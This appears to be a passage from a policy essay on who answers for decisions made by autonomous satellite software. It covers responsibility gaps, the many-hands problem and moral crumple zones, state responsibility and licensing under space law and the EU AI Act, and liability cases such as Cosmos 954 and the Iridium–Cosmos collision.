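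The second premise is true only on a narrow reading of "this particular choice". With the harbour at 3.6 and the wildfire at 3.0, a ship with a weight of 6 gets onto the schedule only if its chance of success is above 0.5. The planner could have worked this out before launch. She didn't know about this ship, but she chose a rule under which a ship beneath broken cloud would lose its place on a busy pass. Other people at the company decided to let the satellite schedule for itself and not to require that every schedule include a distress call.

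Learned models make foresight harder, but they don't remove it. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, tested a system on CogniSAT-6 that finds vessels in successive images and matches them. Over 11 maritime scenes, it achieved recall and precision above 0.8, judged on the size and location of the vessels. Suppose that a ship detector has a recall *r* of exactly 0.8 and that its misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of *n* ships is

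$$P = 1 - r^n$$

For ten ships, the chance that the software will miss at least one is 89%, so the operator can be fairly sure of a miss without knowing which ship it will be.

Matthias anticipated this reply. In a footnote he says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He is right that a miss rate doesn't make a miss deliberate. But somebody looked at the rate, or should have, and decided that it was good enough. Simpson and Müller build their reply to Sparrow on this kind of decision. They ask what level of failure people may tolerate in an autonomous weapon, and argue from the ethics of imposing risk that some malfunctions could be permissible. If a distress service had openly accepted a detector that misses one ship in five, because the alternative was no satellite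 at all, a single miss might be nobody's fault.

A defender of the gap can still distinguish blame for the risk from blame for the death. Suppose two planners at different companies carelessly choose the same weight, and only one of them loses a sailor. If blame is for the risk, both deserve the same amount, and the death adds none. The handbook chapter answers that people who take a risk accept that others may punish them if the harm occurs. Many legal systems work roughly like this, but the practice rests as much on a convention about how to treat luck as on a finding about what people control. I think the gap's defenders are right that blame for a risk is not quite blame for a death, though few families would accept that as a reason to blame nobody.

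Ignorance isn't always an excuse, either. The chapter points out that a driver who runs a red light can't plead that she didn't know the rule, since knowing it was her job. Some satellite operators may be in a similar position. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes satellites that would send down only the image crops around detected vessels, or compress the rest of the scene more heavily. It also notes that researchers rarely measure how much data such detectors save on real scenes once their errors are counted. An operator who flies a detector without measuring its errors may truthfully say that they didn't expect it to miss a ship, but they could have found out that it might.

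### Many hands

The gap's defenders have a stronger reply when several parties contribute to an outcome. Suppose a more careful planner would have given the ship a weight of 7, and a better cloud model would have put its chance of success at 0.45. The table shows the ship's score in each case. The score must exceed 3.0 for the ship to displace the wildfire.

| | Chance 0.40 | Chance 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
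| **Weight 6** | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| **Weight 7** | 2.80 | 3.15 |

Either party can truthfully say that the satellite would have dropped the ship even if that party had done better, because the ship would have been scheduled only if both had done better. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines this problem formally. A way of making decisions has a responsibility gap when it can produce an outcome for which no participant is counterfactually responsible, meaning roughly that none of them could have prevented it alone. If the network adapted by learning in orbit, as the one on SpIRIT did, its developer can also say that the forecast came from a version nobody had delivered.

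*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that accountability for groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. But such a proof applies only where its conditions hold, so an operator may be able to avoid its conclusion by building a system that breaks one of them. The problem in the table's example could easily be remedied by letting one named person at the company schedule any distress call, whatever its score, because that person could then prevent the outcome alone.

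The more general difficulty is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can easily say who answers for which part. Satellites are prone to it. Loring (2026), in *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, describes a typical arrangement in which different companies build the satellite, develop its AI, launch it and operate it, while the launch country, the country of registration and the operator's home country may all differ. For the dropped ship, four parties might defend themselves like this:

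| Party | What it chose | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The weights, and to let the satellite schedule for itself | "Our customers had agreed to these weights." |
| Software author | A scheduler that seeks the highest total score | "It found the best total for the numbers it received." |
| Model developer | How to train the cloud model | "The forecast was within the error we had stated." |
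| Customer (the rescue service) | To file an ordinary request | "Nobody told us that cloud could put a distress call last." |

All four statements can be true and someone can still be responsible. The owner could have asked the developer how often the forecast was wrong for broken cloud. The software author could have warned that ranking targets only by the sum of their scores lets an easy target outrank an urgent one.

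The handbook chapter compares this kind of case to the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out some basic protections. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to establish each person's share. This was a lack of knowledge rather than a true gap, in which there is no culprit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because at least one person could probably have prevented the ferry disaster alone by closing the doors, while nobody could have prevented the outcome alone in the table of scores. An investigator who knew every fact of that case would still find two small shortcomings and no obvious culprit.

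Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* offers a partial answer for armed forces. It replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. The owner, suppliers and customers of a commercial satellite are linked by contracts rather than a chain of command, and those contracts may not specify who has to check the weights.

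### The nearest operator

When responsibility is hard to trace, the public may blame the wrong person rather than no one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

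One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. Elish argues that, by that standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

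A satellite company could make its staff appear responsible for choices its software made. If a duty controller had to approve every avoidance manoeuvre at Starlink's recent rate, about one every 76 seconds, the controller would have little to base each decision on except the software's recommendation. The log would still name the controller as the person who approved any manoeuvre that ended in a collision.

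This complicates the handbook chapter's answer, which is that the most obvious person to blame is the user, meaning the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. But "the user" can mean the person who decided to rely on the system or the person sitting at its controls. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Unlike the epileptic driver, who chose to take the risk, the safety driver took a job in a car whose risks other people had chosen, although she may still be to blame for looking down.

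Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone. Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that the technicians had no way to see. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident. If she is right, a collision in orbit is more likely to produce one than a satellite's failure to photograph a ship, which may go undiscovered for months.

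### States, teams and machines

A state can answer for a satellite by apologising, paying compensation and tightening its licences, without proof that any person was to blame. This doesn't refute Matthias or Sparrow, whose arguments concern blame, but it means less depends on whether they are right. The sailor's family could receive money and an explanation even if philosophers still disagreed about who was to blame. However, *Autonomous Systems, Private Actors, Outer Space and War* (Massingham and Stephens, 2023) finds no state practice on how, or whether, a state would accept an autonomous act by a space object as its own.

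Massingham and Stephens propose, among other things, a collective or "team" responsibility that would exist alongside state responsibility or international criminal law. They say it should make sure that someone deals with errors properly without singling out an individual. For the ship, this could mean that the owner, the software author and the model developer answer together, so that none of them escapes responsibility by blaming the others. It would also take some pressure off the duty controller, and people may report mistakes more freely. Loring credits aviation's incident reporting, which puts learning ahead of blame, with dramatic improvements in safety.

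But a team rule has to define who belongs to the team. It would be harsh to include the rescue service merely because it filed the request. A team rule also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a developer gains little from care if a partner's mistake costs it as much as its own would. One solution is for the team to answer jointly to outsiders and then divide the cost among its members according to fault. Dividing the cost would require the same evidence as blaming individuals, but the family wouldn't have to wait until that was settled.

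The space lawyers Martin and Freeland also reject holding the AI itself accountable. They write that accountability "cannot be relocated to a machine" and call for a transparent chain of human command and control. They think the programmer will usually remain responsible, if anyone can identify that person. Their claim about machines is convincing for present systems, since a scheduler can't pay compensation and blame means nothing to it. Their claim about programmers is weaker, because in the case of the ship, the programmer's code did exactly what the owner had ordered, and the decisions worth questioning were about weights and limits.

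*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that governments and outsiders would benefit from being able to hold a dangerous AI agent directly accountable, or else to pursue someone connected with it, such as an owner. This makes most sense for software that spreads across the internet with nobody in charge. A satellite normally has an operator and at least one launching State, so treating its scheduler as an accountable party would mostly let them shift blame to it.

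### What survives of the gap

Matthias described one gap, but *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing autonomous systems, lists four. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) defines the other three. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain why a decision came about. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

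A company can do much to address the last three before launch. It can arrange to store the reasons for each choice, agree who must explain them, and assign someone to check how the satellite treats distress calls. *AUDITA* also attributes the culpability gap partly to missing evidence, which better records could supply. Records might show that the planner had received a warning about the weight. But if everyone acted reasonably, even perfect records would show only that no one was at fault.

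The remaining errors are those that nobody had reason to expect, and even the handbook chapter concedes that these may leave a gap in responsibility. How often that happens depends on how broadly one describes the error. "The software may fail" is always foreseeable, and would make every operator blameworthy for everything, while "the satellite will drop this ship on this pass" is almost never foreseeable. A fair test, somewhere between these, might be whether a competent engineer would have thought to check for that sort of failure. An operator whose software mistook smoke for cloud would have no excuse, because the danger is obvious to anyone who thinks about fires. An operator might be excused if two software updates each passed every reasonable test but together made the scheduler ignore one stretch of ocean. Once one company had found and published that fault, though, the next to fly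 without checking for it could not use the same excuse.

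## State responsibility, licensing and continuing supervision

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a company's home state may have to answer for the company's satellite even if the company has a good excuse for a fault that no competent engineer would have looked for.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives states three duties. They bear international responsibility for their national activities in outer space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. They must make sure that those activities comply with the treaty. And the "appropriate State" must authorise a company's activities and keep them under continuing supervision. Governments usually authorise activities by issuing a licence. Supervision is harder to define, particularly when a satellite uses software from another country to make choices while out of radio contact.

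### What Article VI changes

Under general international law, a state is responsible for a breach only if the conduct counts as its own. This includes the conduct of its officials and of people who exercise governmental authority or act under the state's control. The conduct of private companies normally doesn't count, although a state can be responsible for failing to prevent something it had a duty to prevent.

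Suppose a company's survey ship, steered by software, cuts across the path of a foreign research vessel on the high seas. The foreign government would have to show that the company's home state controlled the ship or had neglected a duty of its own. If a company's satellite did the same thing in orbit, Article VI would remove that step, provided that operating the satellite was a national activity of the home state. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of space lawyers, calls this remarkable in international law. (The institute's president describes the report as a contribution to discussion and not as the institute's formal position.)

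The foreign government would still need to identify a breach, which for most prioritisation decisions is harder than attributing the decision to a state. China would be responsible for Qimingxing 1 whether or not the Wuhan researchers were acting for the government when their software selected Patna. But India would have to identify a rule that China broke by photographing Patna, and the UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing don't require a state to obtain the consent of the countries its satellites observe.

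A decision to move a satellite is more likely to break a rule. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to act with due regard for the interests of other states, and to consult beforehand if an activity might cause harmful interference. Avoidance software that repeatedly steered a satellite into other operators' paths without warning could put its state in breach. It is much less clear whether one bad manoeuvre would be enough.

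Lawyers disagree about how far the state's responsibility extends. On the broad reading, everything a company does as part of a national activity in space counts as the state's own conduct. On the narrow reading, the state only has to ensure that the company complies with the treaty. The working group reports that most authors favour the broad reading and would include whatever the company's AI does.

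The difference matters most when software does something nobody expected. On the narrow reading, a state that had tested the software thoroughly and watched it closely might have a defence. On the broad reading, careful supervision wouldn't excuse the state if the software's action broke one of the state's obligations.

### "National activity" and "appropriate State"

The treaty defines neither of the terms on which this depends. A national activity might be one that a state's nationals carry out, one that someone carries out from its territory, some combination of these, or something else. The space lawyer Henri Wassenbergh would let each state define the term in its domestic law. Most authors prefer a meaning based on the treaty itself, which would prevent a state from escaping responsibility for a company by writing a definition that excludes it.

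It is also unsettled whether work done on the ground can be an activity "in outer space". The International Institute of Space Law suggests treating AI like the activity it supports. Operating a ground station to track and position a satellite is probably a national activity in outer space, so using AI to run that station would be one too. The same would apply to collision-avoidance software that an operator runs as part of its satellite system.

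By contrast, one could argue that writing navigation software is ordinary work on Earth, even if somebody later uses the software in space. On this view, the developer is like a supplier of cameras, solar panels or engines, and nobody thinks that selling a camera makes the supplier's country responsible for the satellite.

The comparison with a camera maker works well for software that the developer delivers once and never changes. It works less well if the developer sends up new versions during the mission, because the developer can then change what the satellite looks for after launch, while a camera maker can't change the lens.

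Most authors think the "appropriate State" is at least the state with jurisdiction over the space object, which under Article VIII of the treaty is the state that has the object on its register. This view leaves open whether other states also qualify.

### Operator, developer, server and data centre

The working group's example shows how many others there could be. An AI-enabled communications satellite relies partly on cloud computing. Its operator is in State A, and the company that developed the AI and maintains it is in State B. The cloud server is in State C and the data centre in State D. If each state's domestic law gives its government ordinary powers over businesses on its territory, the four could do roughly this:

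| State | Connection | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Operator | Set licence conditions, order the operator to switch the AI off |
| B | AI developer | Inspect the developer, require tests before each update |
| C | Cloud server | Shut the server down |
| D | Data centre | Shut the data centre down |

The governments of C and D could cripple the satellite but would have no particular reason to know what it was doing. The serious candidates are A and B, and the working group could not agree which to choose.

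One member argued that State B could be responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody has to provide the authorisation and continuing supervision that Article VI requires.
2. Developing AI software for use in space falls within the meaning of a national activity in outer space.
3. Probably only State B is able to supervise the maintenance, updates and support of the software.
4. So State B could be responsible under Article VI.

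Other members would hold responsible the state that deploys the satellite and actually controls and operates it, not one that merely provides the servers. That is a good reason to leave out States C and D, but it applies less clearly to State B, whose company does much more than provide servers. The group left the question open. One member, Stefan-Michael Wedenig, wrote a separate 2024 conference paper with Jack Wright Nelson on the software developer's place under Article VI.

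The camera comparison is an objection to the second premise. The third is also open to doubt, because State A can supervise the developer indirectly. It can refuse to license the satellite unless the operator's contract with the developer gives the regulator documents, a copy of the system for testing and notice of every update. If the developer won't sign, the operator has to find another one. This gives State A real influence before launch but much less afterwards, when the operator may depend on that developer for repairs and State A can't order a foreign company to do anything.

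The member's argument relies on maintenance, updates and support, and a developer that only releases a model provides none of these to the operator. The argument would also go too far if supplying a model were enough, because other teams can download Gemma 3, the model in NAVI-Orbital. The developer's home state would then answer for every satellite that carried a copy, including satellites whose operators had never contacted the developer.

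A sensible dividing line would be whether the developer can still change what the satellite does. If the developer's engineers can install new software versions in orbit, State B can supervise those updates because the developer is within its jurisdiction. If only the operator can install them, State A is the better supervisor. State A keeps its own duty in both cases because it licensed the satellite. In the first case, its operator also chose to fly software that somebody else could alter.

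### Supervising software the regulator can't inspect

State A's regulator may never see the model, because the developer may treat it as a trade secret or State B's export controls may prevent its transfer. The International Institute of Space Law points out that systems for autonomous spacecraft navigation can also serve military purposes, which is why governments control their export. Even if the regulator had the model's weights, it couldn't read the reasons for the model's answers directly from them.

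The regulator can still test what the software does. It might present the satellite's planner with thousands of simulated passes and count how often it does something unacceptable. If the true failure rate is *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, the regulator needs a clean run long enough that

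$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 simulated cases without a failure. That rate is realistic, since the 22 failures in SpaceX's latest report come to about one per 9,400 avoidance manoeuvres.

A computer can run 30,000 simulations quickly, but the results hold only for situations like the simulated ones and for the version the regulator tested. SpaceX blamed all 22 events on other people's data or services, and a simulator with clean data wouldn't have produced most of them. The cloud detector on SpIRIT changed in orbit, so a regulator's test on the ground would have covered a network that was no longer in use.

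The working group suggests that authorities re-evaluate AI rules for space every 12 to 24 months, with interim reviews every 6 to 12 months and an immediate review if hardware performance passes a preset threshold. Although this schedule is fast for legislation, it is slow for software. An operator that gave a satellite like YAM-9 a new prompt every week would use 52 to 104 prompts between full re-evaluations.

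A regulator could decide in advance which changes need its approval. An operator would need approval before altering the weight given to distress calls or the collision risk at which a satellite moves, but could simply keep a record when it teaches the satellite to recognise a new type of crop. Changes that only look harmless would be harder to classify. A new cloud model, for instance, changes nobody's formal priority, but its forecasts can still change who gets served.

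Some of the necessary information would have to come from the developer, and procurement contracts offer a model. The European Commission's proposed standard clauses for public bodies that buy AI require the supplier to identify and reduce risks before delivery, provide detailed documentation, and keep it up to date throughout the contract. The working group wants similar clauses for space, with operators answering for risks during the mission and developers for defects in the design or in updates. If a regulator made such clauses a condition of the licence, it would get much of what it needs even without any power over the developer.

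The treaty sets no minimum standard for supervision. To supervise meaningfully, a regulator should at least know which decisions the satellite makes alone, the limits on those decisions, and which software version is on board. It should also be told of failures and be able to order the operator to switch the function off. A state that issued a licence and required nothing more during the satellite's life would struggle to show that its supervision was continuing. The working group also recommends decision logs and clear chains of command, so the regulator would know whom to ask.

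### American imaging licences

Domestic law determines what an operator must do. In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that observe the Earth, the Federal Communications Commission licenses their radio links and reviews their plans for avoiding debris, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches. No agency licenses onboard autonomy as such.

The imaging licence comes closest to regulating what a satellite chooses to observe. Under rules from 2020, the US Commerce Department places each system in one of three tiers, depending on whether similar data is available elsewhere. If foreign suppliers beyond American control already offer much the same data, the system falls into the lowest tier, which has the lightest conditions. The department can order operators in the two higher tiers to temporarily restrict the collection or distribution of data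 for reasons of national security or international obligations. The industry calls these "limited-operations directives" shutter control.

For a conventional satellite, planners on the ground can obey such an order simply by deleting the forbidden area from the schedule. A satellite that picks its own targets has to receive the new limit first. If the operator gets the order just after the satellite has passed over a ground station, the satellite may photograph the area before the limit can be sent. The operator can still withhold the images once they reach the ground, but that may be too late if the order forbids collection and not just distribution. The operator might program the satellite to avoid certain places unless it has had recent contact with the ground, though this would mean losing images that it could lawfully have taken.

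An order restricting satellite images may not cover text produced by onboard analysis. Suppose an order prohibits distributing images of a port, and a satellite with a vision-language model sends down a text report that three warships have left the port. The satellite has distributed no image, but the government may have wanted to keep exactly that information from circulating. A careful operator would ask the department before launch whether its orders cover such text.

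Some limits are permanent, such as a 1996 law that bars US agencies from licensing satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. A planner that can decide on its own to take more detailed images needs a rule like this on board, and a map of where it applies.

Operators also sometimes comply with government requests, as Planet Labs did with its images of Iran. If an operator does so by changing an exclusion zone in onboard software, a customer who later asks why a target disappeared will need to know that the change came from a government request rather than from the planner.

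### The FCC and Starmind

In the largest recent licensing decision, on 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbit. The satellites would process data rather than photograph the Earth, but they would still have to avoid each other and other spacecraft.

Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX has to deploy its first satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Regulators set such deadlines so that a company can't hold unused frequencies that others want. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX has to file a further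 application with a final plan before it deploys any above that altitude.

Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned against the project, and the objections included the risk of collisions. L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX responded with commitments, including one to deploy satellites at lower altitudes first and raise them only once they are known to work. HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* adds that SpaceX must report twice a year on close approaches. HeadTopics is a weak source that wrongly put OneWeb in its headline, but the claim is plausible because SpaceX already files such reports for Starlink.

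These reported conditions cover where the satellites fly, how SpaceX disposes of them and how often they come too close to other objects. None concerns what the satellites' software may decide on its own. There is a good case for regulating results this way, because the FCC doesn't have to judge software it may not understand and SpaceX can improve the software without asking permission.

Starlink's roughly 10,000 satellites made about 20 avoidance manoeuvres each in the latest six-month period. At the same rate, a million Starmind satellites would make about 20 million in six months, or more than one per second, and there would be over 2,000 events in which a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. The true figures could be very different, because Starmind would use other orbits and have far more satellites nearby. But on anything like this scale, FCC staff could not review individual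 decisions, and even reading about the failures would take a dedicated staff.

An earlier licence contained a condition that suits this problem better. In 2022, the FCC approved 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX had asked for. *SpaceX Gets FCC Clearance to Field 7,500 Satellites for Gen2 Starlink Constellation* (Edwards, 2022) reports that SpaceX had to tell the FCC about its measures against collisions and delay further launches if satellite failures exceeded a certain threshold. Such a condition can work even if the regulator doesn't know why the satellites are failing. A future licence could similarly require an operator to return an onboard decision-making function to ground control if its errors exceed an agreed rate. Someone would have to count the errors, though, and an operator can easily fail to notice an image that its satellite never took,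 as the example of the missed fires showed.

The FCC is also poorly suited to settling disputes about whose request comes first. Its Space Modernization Order of July 2026 simplifies licensing and focuses its oversight on spectrum, harmful interference, national security and debris, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). In the Starmind decision, it treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. A rescue service that lost its place in an imaging queue could expect the FCC to treat its complaint the same way, unless national security was involved.

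SpaceX said it would coordinate with the National Science Foundation, and the FCC considered that commitment sufficient to address concerns about optical astronomy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society hopes the coordination will continue but objects that the licence does not formally require it. The same objection would apply to an operator's promise to keep a person in charge of its satellites' choices if the licence did not require it.

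### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Union has no common licence for satellites, and several member states have their own space laws, with different requirements. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the EU Space Act, which would set common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. It would apply to European operators and to foreign ones that offer services in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Under the Commission's draft, it would apply from 1 January 2030.

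The proposal would affect onboard decisions mainly when a satellite manoeuvres. For example, operators would have to subscribe to a collision-avoidance service, so they couldn't rely solely on decisions made on board. The proposal covers whether a satellite is safe, secure and clean, so a scheduler that always put distress calls last could presumably still comply. The proposal also excludes space objects used only for defence or national security.

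### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers in much more detail how software makes decisions, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace situations in which it became dangerous or changed substantially. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

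Nobody can press a stop button during a contact gap. But the Act says oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an operator could argue that fixed onboard limits, plus the power to switch the system off at the next contact, are enough for a satellite that only takes pictures. The argument would be harder to make for a satellite that changes its orbit.

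These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

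Most satellite tasking would probably escape them even then. The Act's list does not mention satellites or Earth observation. Three of its rules come close enough to matter:

- **Critical infrastructure.** The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. Public communications networks belong to that category, so software that keeps a communications satellite working safely might qualify. An imaging satellite is a weaker candidate, because the EU directive to which the Act refers for this category treats space as a separate sector.
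- **Emergencies.** AI that sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical help is high-risk. A scheduler that ranks requests for images doesn't dispatch anyone. But if a coastguard used the satellite's ranking to decide which ship to help first, the system would come very close to this description.
- **Military use.** The Act doesn't apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A shared satellite with both farmers and an army among its customers can't rely on this for its civilian work.

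In the example of the harbour, the wildfire and the ship, the scheduler is therefore probably not high-risk as long as the company sells images and leaves the rescue to others. The provider's intended use matters a great deal under the Act, so a company that advertises its satellite as a tool for directing rescues would take on duties that a competitor with identical software might avoid. Running the software in orbit wouldn't exempt either company, because the Act also covers foreign providers if people use the system's output in the EU.

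### The UN's Legal Subcommittee

National and European rules can't settle which of several states should supervise a satellite. The natural place to discuss this is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose Legal Subcommittee meets in Vienna every year. The International Institute of Space Law report urges the subcommittee to set up a working group on AI governance, modelled on its existing one for space resources. The group would draft guidelines and standards in stages. These would not be binding at first but could develop into binding agreements.

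States show little sign of having taken this up. The subcommittee held its sixty-fifth session from 15 to 22 April 2026. *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), the programme from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), lists meetings of two working groups, one on the five UN space treaties and one on space resources. None of the side events had AI in its title, and many were about the Moon. One, organised by the United States, covered how the country proposes to authorise new commercial activities in space.

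Delegates may have raised AI in their statements, but they had little time to develop the point because the committee limited statements, for this session only, to four minutes in the general debate and three minutes under other items. The programme also includes legal aspects of space traffic management, where software that moves satellites would fit more naturally than software that chooses targets.

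The subcommittee may not have the time a new working group would need. The group on space resources alone had seven meetings on the April schedule, including those just before and after the session, and the UN's shortage of cash has led the committee to discuss reorganising its work. In *The need for an International rules-based framework for Artificial Intelligence technologies*, Mishra (2022) considers a top-down approach unsuitable for AI and prefers one that involves everyone concerned at each stage of a system's life. The International Institute of Space Law report describes a gradual route for managing space traffic. States would begin with national rules and bilateral agreements, turn these into international technical standards, and perhaps end with a central authority like those for civil aviation and shipping. According to the report, a decentralised system would be quicker to set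 up but could leave states with rules that don't match.

States A and B could begin with a bilateral agreement, without waiting for UN negotiations in Vienna. A would license the satellite and review its decisions, while B would require the developer to supply a test copy and announce every update before it reaches the satellite. The agreement would at least give both regulators a reason to notice when the software changes, though it would not settle for other States which of the two is the "appropriate State" under the treaty.

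## Liability for damage

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), or Liability Convention, sets out which states pay if a satellite causes damage. These rules are separate from those on which state should supervise the satellite. The convention opened for signature in March 1972, and 100 countries had ratified it by November 2024, according to *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025). Only governments can bring claims under the convention, so a company that loses a satellite has to persuade a government to claim on its behalf.

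### Who pays, and when

The launching States have the duty to pay. A State qualifies if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If one country's space agency pays a second country's agency to launch a satellite from a base in a third, all three are launching States. The victim can demand the full sum from any of them, and the one that pays can recover shares from the others.

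The definition of a launching State depends entirely on the launch. A country doesn't become a launching State merely because its engineers trained the satellite's software, even if they upload a new version every week.

Whether the victim has to prove fault depends on where the damage happens. The launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove fault in those cases. The launching State can escape liability only to the extent that the claimant State, or someone it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. This defence fails if the launching State's activity broke international law.

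If a launching State's satellite damages another state's satellite in space, the launching State has to pay only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of someone "for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault.

Under the Liability Convention, damage means death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Compensation should put victims in the position they would have been in without the damage. The Convention doesn't cover harm to a launching State's own nationals.

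A state normally has one year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If negotiations have not settled the claim after a further year, either side can demand a Claims Commission. The commission normally has three members, and its award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, considers the procedure for settling claims to be the Convention's main flaw.

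### One claim in more than fifty years

States have rarely used these rules. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* describes Cosmos 954 as the only known case in which one state made a claim against another for damage caused by a space object.

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill, and the search and clean-up lasted until October.

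The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) contains both the claim and the agreement that ended it. The operation cost almost 14 million Canadian dollars, of which Canada claimed $6,041,174.70. The debris had not hit anyone or destroyed a building, so Canada argued that it had damaged property by making part of the country unfit for use. The Soviet Union paid $3 million.

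The agreement does not mention the Convention or admit liability. *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010) describes the payment as ex gratia, meaning that the Soviet Union paid without accepting that it had to, although the agreement does not use that phrase. The only claim ever made therefore produced no ruling on what counts as damage. It was also a comparatively easy case, because the damage was on the ground and one state had built, launched and operated the satellite.

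Liability for a collision in space is harder to establish. On 10 February 2009, about 790 kilometres above Earth, the American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had been out of service since 1995. NASA's *Consequences of the Collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251* (2009) calls it the first accidental hypervelocity collision between two intact satellites. Neither government made a claim.

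It was unclear which state Russia could have claimed against. Iridium, a private American company, had bought the launch of Iridium 33 from Russia, which carried it out from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The United States never registered the satellite with the UN. Von der Dunk argues that Russia and Kazakhstan were therefore launching States of Iridium 33, while the United States could plausibly deny being one. On that reading, Russia would have been a launching State of both satellites and unable to recover anything under the Convention. Pedrazzi reports a majority view that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a private launch count as the home state's own, which would make the United States a launching State too. Three years after the collision, the Secure World Foundation's *Iridium Cosmos collision fact sheet* (2012) still described the question as unclear.

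After Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided, Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite and pointed out that Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre, according to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*. Iridium replied that it had no duty to move the satellite, even if it had known that a collision was coming. The article concludes that neither side had enough evidence to prove fault.

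Von der Dunk explains why the dead satellite, Cosmos 2251, wasn't necessarily at fault. Fault presupposes a choice, and nobody had been able to steer Cosmos 2251 for more than 13 years. Iridium could have moved its satellite if it had received a proper warning. Strictly applied, this reasoning would blame the working satellite for being hit by a piece of junk, which he finds unsatisfactory.

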